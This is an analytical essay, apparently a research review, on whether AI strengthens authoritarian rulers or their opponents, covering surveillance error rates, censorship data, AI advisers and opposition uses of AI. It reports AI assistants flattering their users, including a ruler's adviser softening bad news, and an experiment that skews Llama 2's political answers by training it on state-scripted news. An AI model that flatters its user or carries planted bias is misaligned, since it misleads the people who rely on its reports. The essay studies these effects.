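| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% | 99 | 99% |

The top row applies to a government looking for the handful of people who could lead an uprising. A government willing to question anybody who might join a march is nearer the bottom, and its flags will be right much more often.

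Rarity is also less of a problem when the ruler watches his own elite, whose members removed more than two-thirds of the fallen dictators in Svolik's count. If five of 500 generals, ministers and security chiefs are plotting, the original 99 percent test finds all five and wrongly flags about five others. The ruler could easily have all ten followed. But he has few past plots to train such a test on, and plotters at this level know how the security service works. Mistakes also do the ruler more harm here, because arresting a loyal general loses him an able commander and gives the remaining generals a reason to move against him first.

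AI assistants could take over some of the checking. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human review slows the process, so alerts pile up and the speed that made AI attractive is lost. Suppose an assistant reads the files of the 10,000 innocent people and ten threats from the first example. It clears 99 of every 100 innocent people and one of the ten threats. The police are left with 109 names, nine of them real threats. The assistant's check helps only if the files contain information that the first test did not use. If a man's phone records made him look like a conspirator, an assistant that reads the same records will probably flag him too.

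The police can also respond to a flag in stages. If they read someone's messages more closely for a month and he never finds out, he has no new grievance. They can therefore set a low threshold for watching people and a high one for arresting them. Before AI, this took a great many readers. As reading becomes cheaper, the ruler faces less of a trade-off between missing opponents and arresting harmless people.

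Some governments tolerate false positives. Jennifer Pan, whom Truex interviewed, says Chinese officials have incentives to accept many of them, even to the point of mass internment, to avoid missing a real threat. Citizens do not always object either. Zirui Yang argues in *Censoring the Small Stuff* that people come to see censorship as normal once it extends beyond plainly political material. Margaret Roberts, whom Truex also interviewed, adds that more accurate surveillance might provoke less backlash and so be stronger.

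Better AI can therefore reduce false alarms much more than Anastasopoulos and Lian allow, though wrongly flagging even one person in 10,000 would produce 140,000 false alarms in a country of 1.4 billion. They are more convincing when they distinguish between two tasks. AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, as the Moscow metro arrests showed, but it is much less reliable at picking out future opponents from people the state knows nothing in particular about.

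### Evasion and falsified records

An error rate of one in 10,000 is also hard to verify, because the police would have to find out when they were wrong. Police who extract confessions will record innocent suspects as successes, and a model retrained on those records will flag more people like them. Opponents the police never noticed won't appear in the records.

Opponents also change their behaviour. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the police track phones, organisers leave theirs at home, and if a platform blocks a word, users write another that sounds the same. Some evasion is unintentional. On a recent trip to China, Pan saw women everywhere wearing sun masks that left only their eyes and mouths visible, which also hid their faces from the cameras.

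A better model does not end this contest, because it too learns from past behaviour. But evasion also hinders the opponents. Organisers without phones take longer to gather a crowd, and some intended readers will not understand a pun that gets past the censor.

Censors can also react quickly. At a military parade in September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Nobody could have trained a system on that conversation in advance, but Law recounts that discussion on Chinese platforms rose briefly and then disappeared. One user of the messaging app WeChat reported that his joke about immortality vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague he had sent it to. Law presents this as an example of AI-enabled censorship, although a simple list of banned words could have done the same once officials had noticed the subject.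 Users can evade censorship most easily in the hours or days before officials notice a subject.

The ruler's own officials distort the data too. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local authorities to suppress alerts when the centre demands stability, and to exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Firms that sell surveillance software also have reason to overstate how well it works. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a statistical paper on classifying tampered text, describes how local officials distort the data on Chinese social media. The central government censors selectively, because it wants to learn from citizens' posts and use them to monitor local officials. Local governments have no right to censor, but they may bribe platform employees to delete complaints about local government. A more capable model might detect that one city has suspiciously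 few complaints, but it cannot recover the content of the missing ones.

### An experiment with censored data

People who live under censorship also censor themselves. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed 523 Chinese social media users and found that 90.4 percent censored their own posts to some degree. Their reasons included keeping their accounts and avoiding a police summons.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang tested how repression affects AI. The more a state represses, the less useful information its data contain, and the worse any AI trained on them performs. Yang first called this the "digital dictator's dilemma" and later the "authoritarian data problem".

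He started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, they date from the beginning of the Covid pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, so people had less reason to be careful. He also obtained the model that a real Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. With those scores, he could simulate a population that withholds or disguises its riskier posts and test how well AI would censor after learning from the resulting data.

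The system's accuracy fell as repression increased. It fell further in a simulated crisis, when people stopped censoring themselves and used language missing from the training data. Censorship failures are most dangerous in a crisis, because a small protest can grow into a national one within days.

More data of the same kind barely helped, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 1 percent of the 10 million posts, or 100,000, would be critical if people were candid. If 95 percent of the critics keep quiet, 5,000 critical posts remain, mostly the mildest. Collecting another 10 million posts adds 5,000 more mild complaints and still almost nothing from the angriest people.

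The political scientist Henry Farrell reports in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) that accuracy improved significantly once the model had seen uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter. Pluralistic adds that it remained far less accurate than a model trained on candid posts. Law says one reason for the gap is that political slang on Weibo differs from the language people use abroad, and foreigners hired to produce examples would not know it. He advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that they do not teach the censors new code words.

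The experiment is good evidence that self-censorship damages a censor's training data, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to what rulers face now. Even the early pandemic posts were not fully candid, because the people who wrote them had lived with censorship for decades, so the real loss of information may be larger than the one Yang simulated. On the other hand, the experiment measures accuracy by agreement with one company's idea of what is sensitive, and a post that the company's model would remove may pose no danger to the government.

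Language models may also make censorship less dependent on local data. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of text, much of it from countries without such censorship, and an official can describe a newly forbidden subject to them in ordinary words. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, doubts that better algorithms or more computing power would solve the problem. But his own result with Twitter shows that text from outside makes a difference, and governments can get plenty of it. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warn that democracies are supplying useful data for repression in this way.

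Text from abroad is much less useful for finding out what citizens think. A model can learn from it how an angry person writes about a corrupt mayor, but not whether people in a particular city are angry with theirs. To find that out, the ruler needs those people to speak, and they have learned from repression not to. AI is therefore more likely to solve his censorship problem than to show him how much support he has.

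A ruler may be able to govern without accurate information. A reader commenting on Farrell's article wrote that the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 without reliable data of this kind, relying on local officials and informants. Farrell mentions two other sources, opinion polls that only officials may read and systems for receiving petitions. AI misleads a ruler in a way that matters only if it leaves him worse informed than these methods did, or more confident in equally bad information. His ignorance also helps his opponents only if they are better informed than he is, and in the model of Gehlbach and colleagues they are not.

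### An AI assistant as the ruler's adviser

Ministers keep bad news from a ruler because he can dismiss or imprison them. An AI assistant has no job to lose, so the ruler might hope to learn from it what his ministers will not tell him. Roberts similarly says in the interview with Truex that a government that uses machines for surveillance depends less on people whose interests differ from its own.

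An assistant could be especially useful for comparing reports. Suppose a governor reports a record harvest, while less grain leaves his province by rail and the price of bread goes up. A model given all three sets of figures could point out the contradiction in minutes. A human adviser could do the same, but only if he had the time and was willing to make an enemy of the governor.

The check fails if the governor also controls the rail and price figures. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that this kind of problem is general. Officials manipulate any figures that affect their careers, and machine learning does not change their reasons for doing so. Machine learning can also add to the bias, because decisions based on a biased model can produce more biased data. This happens in democracies too, but critics there can point it out in public. Farrell later described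 the essay's bolder statements as "plausibility claims".

American policing offers some evidence for the loop. Pluralistic describes a study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave drug-arrest records from Oakland, California, to a crime-prediction program called PredPol. The program recommended sending police to a largely Black, working-class neighbourhood, although survey data indicated that people used drugs all over the city. When the researchers simulated the arrests that would follow and added them to the data, the program became more confident in its original advice.

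The same could happen in a search for dissidents. If two towns have equal numbers of dissidents but the police put twice as many officers in the first, they might arrest 20 there and ten in the second. A model trained on those arrests would recommend the same division of officers, who would again arrest 20 and ten. The forecast would look accurate, and the ruler would never learn that the towns are alike. Lum and Isaac could expose the error in Oakland because they had an independent survey. A ruler could commission one, but people who are afraid of him may not answer it honestly.

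The ruler's AI assistant may also have learned from his own propaganda. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training a model on text that has survived state censorship. Such a model may be less likely to express views the state prohibits. The imbalance between censored and uncensored Chinese text is large. According to Yang, Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, has 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China bans, has 1.3 million.

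A small amount of propaganda can shift a model's answers. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment with Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta that had been trained on little or no Chinese state media. After researchers trained it further on 6,400 news items that followed state scripts, its answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 items, its answers described China as democratic, while the original model's described it as an autocracy. Llama 2 is an old and fairly small model, and the experiment used general political questions. It did not test the specific questions a ruler would more often ask, such as whether a new tax will cause riots.

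Censorship of chatbots is also incomplete, which helps a ruler who wants the truth. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, asked chatbots about a driver who had deliberately hit a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang province. Most had no information about it, but the Chinese model Kimi-K2 gave a detailed answer using WeChat articles that were no longer online. Some censorship happens in the app rather than in the model. Pan was asking the Chinese assistant DeepSeek about tickets for the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up, and the app deleted the whole conversation. A ruler's staff could give him a version without that filter, but they could less easily restore what was missing from the training data.

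Flattery may be harder to remove. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. A ruler's private assistant could easily be worse, because the engineers who adjust it are his subordinates. He may blame them if it tells him his war is going badly, so they have the same reason to soften its answers that a minister has to soften a report.

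A ruler can partly protect himself from misleading answers by putting the same question to several models, including foreign ones, without revealing who is asking or which answer he prefers. This may well give him a franker view of a public policy or a foreign army than his cabinet would. He will learn less about his generals' loyalty, because the generals produce most of the evidence. Candid advice also has to be heeded, and it would have helped Saddam Hussein before he attacked Kuwait only if he had listened to it.

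### The belief that surveillance sees everything

Surveillance can keep people quiet even when it works badly. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after a round prison imagined by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which one guard could look into any cell at any time. The prisoners behave because they never know when he is looking. Likewise, citizens who believe that AI reads everything will censor themselves far more than the state's actual ability to monitor them warrants.

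Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that obedience later harms the ruler because it hides discontent from him. When the AI system fails in public, people learn that others have disobeyed without being punished, and fear can turn into anger. They see this in Tehran, where cameras could not make women cover their hair. They also cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people who watch an algorithm make mistakes become less willing to rely on it.

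That research is a poor guide to fear of surveillance, however. People who stop trusting a forecasting program can ignore it, but they cannot ignore a police camera just because it makes mistakes. Unpredictable errors may even make them more careful, since they cannot be sure which behaviour is safe. The bluff is also partly true, because Moscow's metro surveillance system did identify Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court. People who have seen cameras fail to stop a march may still expect the police to come to their homes a week later.

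A visible failure is therefore more dangerous to the ruler when it shows people how many others share their views than when it only shows that the software is unreliable. He bans demonstrations because they also show people how many others agree with them.

### Protest in China and Iran

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's pandemic controls. The Health Code system assigned each person a colour that could determine whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people ended up in quarantine with a red code, no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. In October 2022, banners denouncing the "dictator" appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. The next month, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for censors to ban. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest relaxation of the controls since the pandemic began.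 It also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which the state tightens its controls, meets resistance and suddenly loosens them. The unexplained red codes fit the theory, but much of the rest does not. In Henan province, officials reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. The system did what the officials wanted, so this was not a prediction error. Lockdowns also confined people with green codes, and a more accurate code would not have spared them. Pan thinks the backlash came because the lockdowns disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. Surveillance that harms only a small minority may not provoke a similar backlash, particularly if everyone else credits it with reducing street crime.

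The 2022 protests won a change of policy, though economic and administrative strain was also pushing the government toward it. The protests did not remove anyone from the leadership. Anastasopoulos and Lian do not show that Chinese leaders had been relying on an AI forecast of calm, so the episode is weak evidence that AI misled them.

After the protests that began in Iran in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979, which reached all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, which is the top of the wide range that Carothers and Carrier give.

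The cameras clearly did not prevent an uprising, but they were built to recognise bare heads, so this is little evidence about systems meant to forecast a revolt. Whatever Iran's rulers failed to foresee, the protesters could not win because enough armed men were willing to shoot.

Continued protest in both countries does not show that surveillance fails, because nobody knows how many protests there would have been without it. The same problem applies to the China Dissent Monitor's rising counts, which PRIO cites. Suppose a country has 1,000 protests one year and 1,300 the next, after the police install new software. The software could have prevented protests, had no effect, or provoked them. If a slowing economy would otherwise have produced 2,000 protests, the software prevented 700. If there would have been 1,300 anyway, it did nothing, and if there would have been only 1,100, it provoked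 200.

Many of the Chinese protests also do not directly threaten the ruler. PRIO lists unpaid wages, seized land, pollution and local corruption among the causes. When people march against a mayor who steals land, the central government learns something the mayor would have hidden, and it may prefer to let some of these marches happen. If so, a rising number of protests could mean that the ruler is better informed.

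Separating these possibilities requires a comparison like the one in "AI-tocracy", which favoured the software in China. A similar test in Iran would need cities that received the cameras at different times and a record of protests from before the first cameras were installed.

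## The case that AI helps challengers

Governments employ thousands of analysts, speechwriters, lawyers and translators. A protest movement may have a few volunteers who do this work in the evenings, or nobody who can do it. An AI assistant can do some of each job for the price of a subscription. AI may therefore add much more to the movement than to the government, even if the government has a better model.

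In *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, Persily (2024) says AI will help challengers in ordinary elections compete with well-funded incumbents, even if they cannot afford advertisements, a jingle or a team to talk to voters online and by phone. Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks AI helps all actors, good and bad, pursue the goals they already had. His other example is a foreign intelligence service that can now produce disinformation in languages its staff know poorly. The challenger he describes lacks only money, whereas an opponent of an authoritarian ruler may also be in prison and cannot advertise on state television.

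The argument that AI helps challengers is most convincing for skills they lack altogether. An assistant can give legal help to a group with no lawyer, while a justice ministry already has lawyers, whose work it can only speed up. For work that both sides already do, the advantage depends on how the assistant adds capacity. If it does the routine work of two people, it doubles the capacity of an exile group with two volunteers but adds only 1 percent to that of a ministry with 200 analysts and writers. If it speeds up everyone who uses it by the same amount, the ministry gains more in total because it has more people.

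AI could also help rivals inside the regime. A general or a minister has plenty of staff, but he cannot ask them to help with a plot, since any of them might report him. An AI assistant could analyse files and draft documents for him without another person finding out, provided nobody can read his requests. Insiders have removed far more dictators than crowds have, so this could matter more than anything AI does for protesters. No plotter is publicly known to have used AI this way, though a successful one would have little reason to reveal it.

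### The work a movement could hand over

Corruption often leaves traces in documents that nobody has time to read. If a government publishes 30,000 contracts and each takes 15 minutes to check, one person working full time needs nearly four years to finish. An AI assistant could pick out the few hundred whose winners share an address or a surname with an official, and volunteers could check those by hand.

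Russian activists did something similar before AI assistants existed. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025), a report on a December 2024 workshop held by Harvard's Ash Center, describes how they used AI to scan millions of hours of polling-station video from the 2018 election. An algorithm counted the people who entered, voted and left, and looked for unusual movements near the ballot boxes, which helped the activists identify likely cases of ballot stuffing. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to watch a million hours of video, so AI made the investigation possible. The government then stopped releasing election footage. Movements that investigate the state usually depend on records it chooses to publish, and better AI doesn't help them if nobody outside the government has the records.

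AI could also help opponents defend themselves in court, where authoritarian governments often wear them down. Sloan's *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (2024) reports that Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, and his wife faced over 170 cases in early 2024. An assistant could keep track of the deadlines, compare the charges and draft routine motions for a lawyer to correct. This help is worth much less where judges do what the ruler wants. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the authorities charged at least four journalists with terrorism and denied all of them a private lawyer, according to Latin America Reports' *Operation Retweet* (2024). Assistants can also help citizens write laws. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) argues that generative AI makes it easier to draft a proposal and mobilise support for a popular vote on it, but a movement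 can use this only where the government allows such votes.

Exiles need translators to put testimony from home before foreign courts, journalists and parliaments. AI translation is cheap and quick, but participants in the Harvard workshop warned that AI tools may be unavailable or work badly in less common languages, which are often the languages of persecuted minorities. So far, the use of AI translation is better documented on the ruler's side, among the Chinese operators whom OpenAI exposed.

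Movements also tend to do better when they plan ahead. At a second Ash Center workshop, in December 2025, participants discussed giving a specially trained model a movement's plans and asking it how the government might respond. Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026), in *AI for Democracy Movements*, think this could reveal weaknesses in the plans before the police find them. They also warn that assistants invent facts, miss local circumstances and flatter their users. Flattery could mislead organisers about the safety of a march as easily as it could mislead a ruler about the progress of a war.

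Participants in the first workshop hoped AI could map a ruler's "pillars of support", the institutions whose cooperation keeps him in power. Such a map could be very valuable, since the protests in Romania and Bangladesh succeeded only when soldiers or officials stopped cooperating. But challengers, like rulers, have trouble learning what people privately think. A colonel who doubts the ruler keeps it to himself, so an AI assistant may find no record of his doubts.

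Many organisers know little about digital security. An AI assistant can explain how to encrypt a phone, check a suspicious link or remove location data from a photograph. Some participants in the first workshop also suggested using predictive AI to identify infiltrators. A movement that did this would face the same problem with false alarms as the police. If five of its 1,000 active members were informers, a test that is 99 percent accurate would also wrongly flag about ten loyal members. The police can quietly watch suspects before acting, but a movement usually can't, and a false accusation may do more to split it than the informers would have.

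Making campaign material is probably the easiest of these tasks to hand over to AI. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026), a study of Taiwan's Bluebird protests, points out that anyone with a smartphone can now make a high-quality image in seconds at almost no cost. Getting people to see the image is harder. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) concluded that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on the results of the 2024 elections. An extract from the paper, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, mentions the difficulty of reaching the intended audience and the limited success of AI-driven microtargeting, which tailors messages to small groups of voters. Models have improved since 2024, but an opposition that the state keeps off television still has to find its audience elsewhere.

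### Speaking for people in prison or in hiding

The best-known opposition uses of AI gave a voice or a face to people who could not safely appear in public. Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, had been in jail since August 2023, and his party, the PTI, said the authorities would not let it hold rallies. In December it held one online. According to Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023), Khan sent a shorthand script through his lawyers, and the party expanded it into a speech in his style. Software from ElevenLabs then read it in a copy of his voice. The four-minute speech came at the end of a five-hour broadcast, and a caption appeared at intervals to identify the voice as AI. The broadcast drew more than 4.5 million views, although the monitoring group NetBlocks recorded seven hours of restrictions on social media.

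AI supplied only the voice, while Khan provided the ideas and his lawyers carried them out of prison. The party already had a large online following from earlier campaigns. A business manager in Lahore told reporters that the voice was unconvincing, the grammar was strange and nothing could replace a real rally.

Nover reports in *AI will upset democracies, dictatorships, and elections* that Khan's allies, who had to run as independents, won the largest share of the vote in the February 2024 election. Khan's cloned voice then delivered a victory speech claiming a two-thirds majority, though Sloan notes that the party had not won even a simple majority. The party's two main rivals announced that they would form a coalition without it. Nobody knows how many votes the cloned voice won, because Khan was already very popular. Even if it won many, his opponents could still keep his party out of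 government.

In Venezuela, journalists used AI to avoid being recognised. After the July 2024 election, outlets were already publishing articles without bylines to protect their reporters, but a news video normally needs a presenter. On 13 August, more than 12 independent outlets launched Operación Retuit ("Operation Retweet"), a series of short videos with two AI-generated presenters, La Chama ("the girl") and El Pana ("the friend"). GZERO Media's *Meet Venezuela's new AI broadcasters* describes how the presenters tell viewers that the news is real even though they are not.

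Journalists still did all the reporting and checking, and officials who wanted to find them could look for clues other than their faces. An older method, such as a voice-over with still pictures, would also have hidden their faces, though perhaps with less appeal to viewers. Government-sponsored campaigns in Venezuela had already used AI presenters to spread fake news a year earlier, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024).

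It is not clear whether the videos brought the outlets a larger audience. In Nieman Lab's *Collaboration helps keep independent journalism alive in Venezuela* (2024), the director of one independent site, Runrun.es, discussed a different project, an app that carried its stories. He said traffic had grown a lot but attributed the growth to increased interest in Venezuela. The effect of the AI presenters would be hard to measure for the same reason, because they appeared at the height of a political crisis.

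The Belarusian opposition used AI to hold conversations. President Aleksandr Lukashenko allowed only loyal candidates to stand in the parliamentary election of February 2024. The opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, who lives in exile in Lithuania, endorsed an AI candidate, Yas Gaspadar, a chatbot that presented itself as a 35-year-old from Minsk. "He cannot be arrested!" she wrote, according to Semafor's *Belarusian opposition endorses AI candidate*. The chatbot's creators claimed it was the first AI candidate to appear on the lists, but RTÉ's *The Belarusian leader with Irish ties using AI against a dictator* makes clear that it was not on the ballot.

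ChatGPT generated Gaspadar's answers. The campaign called for the release of political prisoners, a new constitution and free elections. Tsikhanouskaya told RTÉ that Belarusians could go to prison for talking to her or commenting on opposition channels, but that asking a chatbot about politics was not a crime, "at least not yet". Unlike a leaflet or a recorded speech, the chatbot could answer each person's questions, and it did so without putting them in contact with a known dissident. This works only if the authorities don't treat the conversation itself as evidence. Gaspadar attracted attention abroad, but there is no public evidence that it changed many minds in Belarus, and the election went ahead as Lukashenko had arranged it.

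### Bangladesh, Nepal and Hungary

None of these three uses of AI removed a ruler. Feldstein and Joshi point to three countries where leaders did lose office and where they think technology helped the opposition. In Hungary, which had become increasingly autocratic under Viktor Orbán, they say his opponents exposed corruption and opened communication channels outside the state-controlled media, which helped turn the election against him. In Bangladesh and Nepal, young protesters used smartphones and social media to spread anger at nepotism and self-dealing.

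Feldstein and Joshi do not name an AI tool in any of the three cases, even though they discuss them in an essay about AI. Hungarian campaigners may well have used AI assistants to edit videos or write posts, but that is a guess. Carothers and Carrier attribute Sheikh Hasina's fall in Bangladesh to huge crowds and to the officials and soldiers who abandoned her. The fall of these governments is evidence that opponents can use digital technology successfully, but not that AI gave them an advantage.

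Nepal is the easiest case to check because journalists followed the technology closely. In August and early September 2025, young Nepalis posted photographs of the expensive lives of politicians' children, whom they called "Nepo Kids". Body & Data's *Media Monitoring of the GenZ Protest in Nepal* (2026) reports that the campaign spread through memes, TikTok videos and photographs. The government then blocked 26 social media platforms that had failed to register with it. AFP's *From Discord to Bitchat, tech at the heart of Nepal protests* (2025) reports that many people got round the block with VPNs, which route a connection through another country. One provider said sign-ups from Nepal rose 6,000 percent in three days. Others downloaded Bitchat, a messaging app that works over Bluetooth if the internet goes down.

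On 8 September police killed at least 19 protesters. The next day larger crowds set fire to parliament, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 145,000 people joined a server on the chat app Discord. Many there proposed the former chief justice Sushila Karki as interim leader, and she took office within days. A Nepali journalist told AFP that technology had played "an almost decisive role", referring to social media rather than AI.

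There are a few traces of AI in the uprising. Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, found that many of the protest posts used AI-generated visuals. Republica's *Coordinated fake social media accounts drove Nepal's Gen Z protest* reports Cyabra's further claim that fake accounts spread messages to over 326 million potential viewers worldwide. That is more than ten times Nepal's population, so the figure is little help in estimating how many Nepalis saw the posts or protested because of them. The AI images may have made some posts more striking, but the campaign's main evidence was photographs that the politicians' children had posted themselves.

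The other trace comes from after Oli's fall. The Times' *Nepali protesters use ChatGPT to pick their new leader* reported that the movement asked ChatGPT for potential interim leaders and received a list. If so, ChatGPT may have helped a leaderless crowd start a discussion, which is useful when nobody has the authority to propose names. But the crowd had already driven out the prime minister, and the members of the Discord server debated the options themselves. Oli's government was also elected, so Nepal is weak evidence of what protesters could achieve against a government ready to kill thousands, as Iran's was.

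### How quickly movements adopt AI

Most movements have so far made little use of AI. After the December 2024 workshop, Chenoweth described their adoption as "relatively slow" and warned that this might be widening the gap between them and the governments they oppose. In a postscript to *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop*, Chenoweth suggested that adoption was slow mainly because many people did not know what the tools could and could not do, and less because they disliked algorithms. Activists had mostly discussed AI as a threat, because governments could use it to watch and target them.

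The gap may be closing. The postscript, written about three months after the workshop, mentions new training from two organisations that work with activists, CANVAS and Social Movement Technologies. By the December 2025 workshop, organisers were trying out many kinds of tools, and participants found that some of their beliefs from the year before were out of date. Slow adoption is therefore a weak objection to the claim that AI could help challengers, though it is a good reason to doubt that AI has helped them much yet. A ruler who adopts the tools two years before challengers do may also use that time to arrest the people who would have learned to use them.

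Neither workshop report quantifies how slow movements have been to adopt AI, either by giving the share that use it or by comparing that share with a figure for governments. The two workshops had 19 and 24 participants, including experienced activists, but their impressions can't replace a survey. Chenoweth and colleagues caution against generalising from early adopters, particularly movements based in the United States. To find out whether the tools work, they planned to rigorously evaluate the most promising ones in autumn and winter 2026.

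Khan's speech, the Venezuelan presenters and Gaspadar are famous cases, but they are also a poor guide to what AI can do for challengers today, because they date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools could copy a voice, animate a face or answer a question. AI systems can now carry out long tasks with little supervision. This could be a much bigger change for a group of volunteers than a cloned voice, because it would give them something closer to an office staff.

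### Whether AI can build trust

People who protest under an authoritarian government risk prison or worse, and they are more likely to take that risk with friends than in response to a message from a stranger. Chenoweth and colleagues cite research finding that movements with deep roots in their communities mobilise more people and succeed more often. Participants in the second workshop agreed that AI could not replace these personal ties. Some feared it would weaken the ties, as social media may have done by letting movements grow very large without local organisation to hold them together.

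AI plausibly gives experienced organisers more time to meet people by handling their paperwork. But newcomers often learn the work and get to know one another by doing the dull jobs that AI would take over. A movement that saves hundreds of hours in its first year might therefore have fewer capable organisers in its third.

AI may also be able to talk to supporters on a challenger's behalf. Practitioners who had used chatbots to contact supporters told the second workshop that many people responded well even when they knew they were not talking to a human. The practitioners suspected that people liked getting a reply to what they had said, which a mass email does not offer. Such replies might help persuade someone to sign a petition or attend a lawful meeting. The practitioners' experience is much weaker evidence that a chatbot could persuade someone to face armed police, or an officer to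 disobey an order. The officer needs to know whether his colleagues will disobey too, and a chatbot cannot promise that on their behalf.

### Damage to genuine evidence

Challengers rely on people believing their footage. A video of soldiers shooting into a crowd can bring out more protesters and make other soldiers hesitate. Once everyone knows that AI can produce such a video, the ruler can call the real one a fake. He may only need to leave people unsure whether it is real. Doubt can hurt him too, since people may stop believing state television, but an uncertain public is more likely to stay at home than to revolt.

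Even if fakes are rare, a ruler can take advantage of people's uncertainty about what is real, without making any fakes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, notes that deceptive AI fakes of candidates and events were less common in the 2024 elections than researchers had expected. Persily argues that panic about AI has been a bigger problem for democracy than the AI images. When the Carnegie Endowment surveyed Californians in the summer of 2025, only 8 percent were very confident that they could tell real content from fake online.

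Nepal shows how the two sides can use the same technology differently. The protesters who brought Oli down had depended on real crowds and photographs of them. Before the March 2026 election, supporters of his party circulated what looked like drone photographs of a rally, and senior leaders reposted them, claiming a crowd of more than 500,000. Taipei Times (2026) reports that fact-checkers at the site TechPana traced the images to ChatGPT. They caught this fake, but people may be more suspicious of the next photograph of a huge crowd, whoever takes it.

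Movements can also damage their own credibility. Chenoweth and colleagues ask whether activists should make deepfakes of their opponents or flood legislators with invented letters from constituents, and warn that fabricated material could make people distrust the movement. Khan's party and the Venezuelan journalists avoided much of this risk by labelling their AI content. Labelling does not, however, help a protester whose genuine video the government calls a fake.

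Other witnesses are the best protection for someone whose genuine video might be dismissed as fake. Suppose a viewer thinks any one video of a shooting has a 30 percent chance of being fake. If three strangers filmed the shooting from different places, and each video is equally doubtful, the chance that all three are fake is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent. A movement can therefore recover much of the trust lost to AI fakes by collecting several recordings of the same event, with the time and place of each. But the calculation assumes that the videos are independent, and a ruler can still claim that the same people made them all.

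## Whether opponents obtain comparable AI

The companies that make the best-known AI assistants do not offer them in every country. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists the places where ChatGPT is available. Algeria, Azerbaijan and Bahrain are on the list, so government critics there can open an account on the same terms as users in Belgium. Belarus is not on the list, although ChatGPT generated the answers of Yas Gaspadar, the Belarusian opposition's chatbot candidate.

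OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. *Countries where ChatGPT is banned in 2026*, a guide from a company that sells chatbots, lists all three among about 20 countries that block or restrict ChatGPT or cannot get it. The guide attributes the lack of access in these three countries to their governments, but OpenAI would refuse users there even if the governments allowed ChatGPT.

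The absence of American assistants in China spurred the growth of models from local companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A Chinese dissident can therefore use a strong assistant, quite possibly the same one the police use. But she signs up with a phone number registered in her legal name, and the company that runs the assistant answers to the government.

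Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* cites the IT expert Alexander Isavnin, who says that Russian models lag behind American and Chinese ones and cannot generate text in Cyrillic. The first claim is plausible, but the second cannot be right as stated, because GigaChat and YandexGPT, which the article names, both answer in Russian. Iran has no developer near the frontier, so the government and its opponents both depend on foreign models.

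| Form of access | The government in China, Russia or Iran | A dissident at home | An exile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Domestic assistants in China and Russia; American ones only against the supplier's rules | The same domestic assistants, under a traceable phone number; American ones through a VPN, against the supplier's rules | Almost any assistant, legally |
| Paid programmatic use | Chinese models; American ones through subsidiaries or contractors | Needs a foreign bank card as well as a VPN | Almost any model on sale |
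| Open-weight model run privately | The largest models, on state servers | Small models on a laptop | Large models on rented servers |
| Model retrained for one's own purposes | Yes, with state records and paid engineers | Possible in principle, with little data and few skilled people | Possible with money and volunteers |
| Exclusive use of a frontier model | No known case | No | No |

### Barriers for opponents

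OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend anyone who uses ChatGPT from a country it doesn't support. A VPN can hide the user's location, but OpenAI also blocks people who pay with a method from an unsupported country, and Russian and Iranian bank cards rarely work abroad. A relative in a supported country could pay instead, but OpenAI's software may still detect the user's location and close the account.

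Officials face the same rules but have more ways to get around them. A ministry can work through a company abroad or keep several spare accounts, while an organiser who loses her only account has to find another payment card and phone number. Rules meant to keep AI away from authoritarian governments can therefore restrict citizens more than officials.

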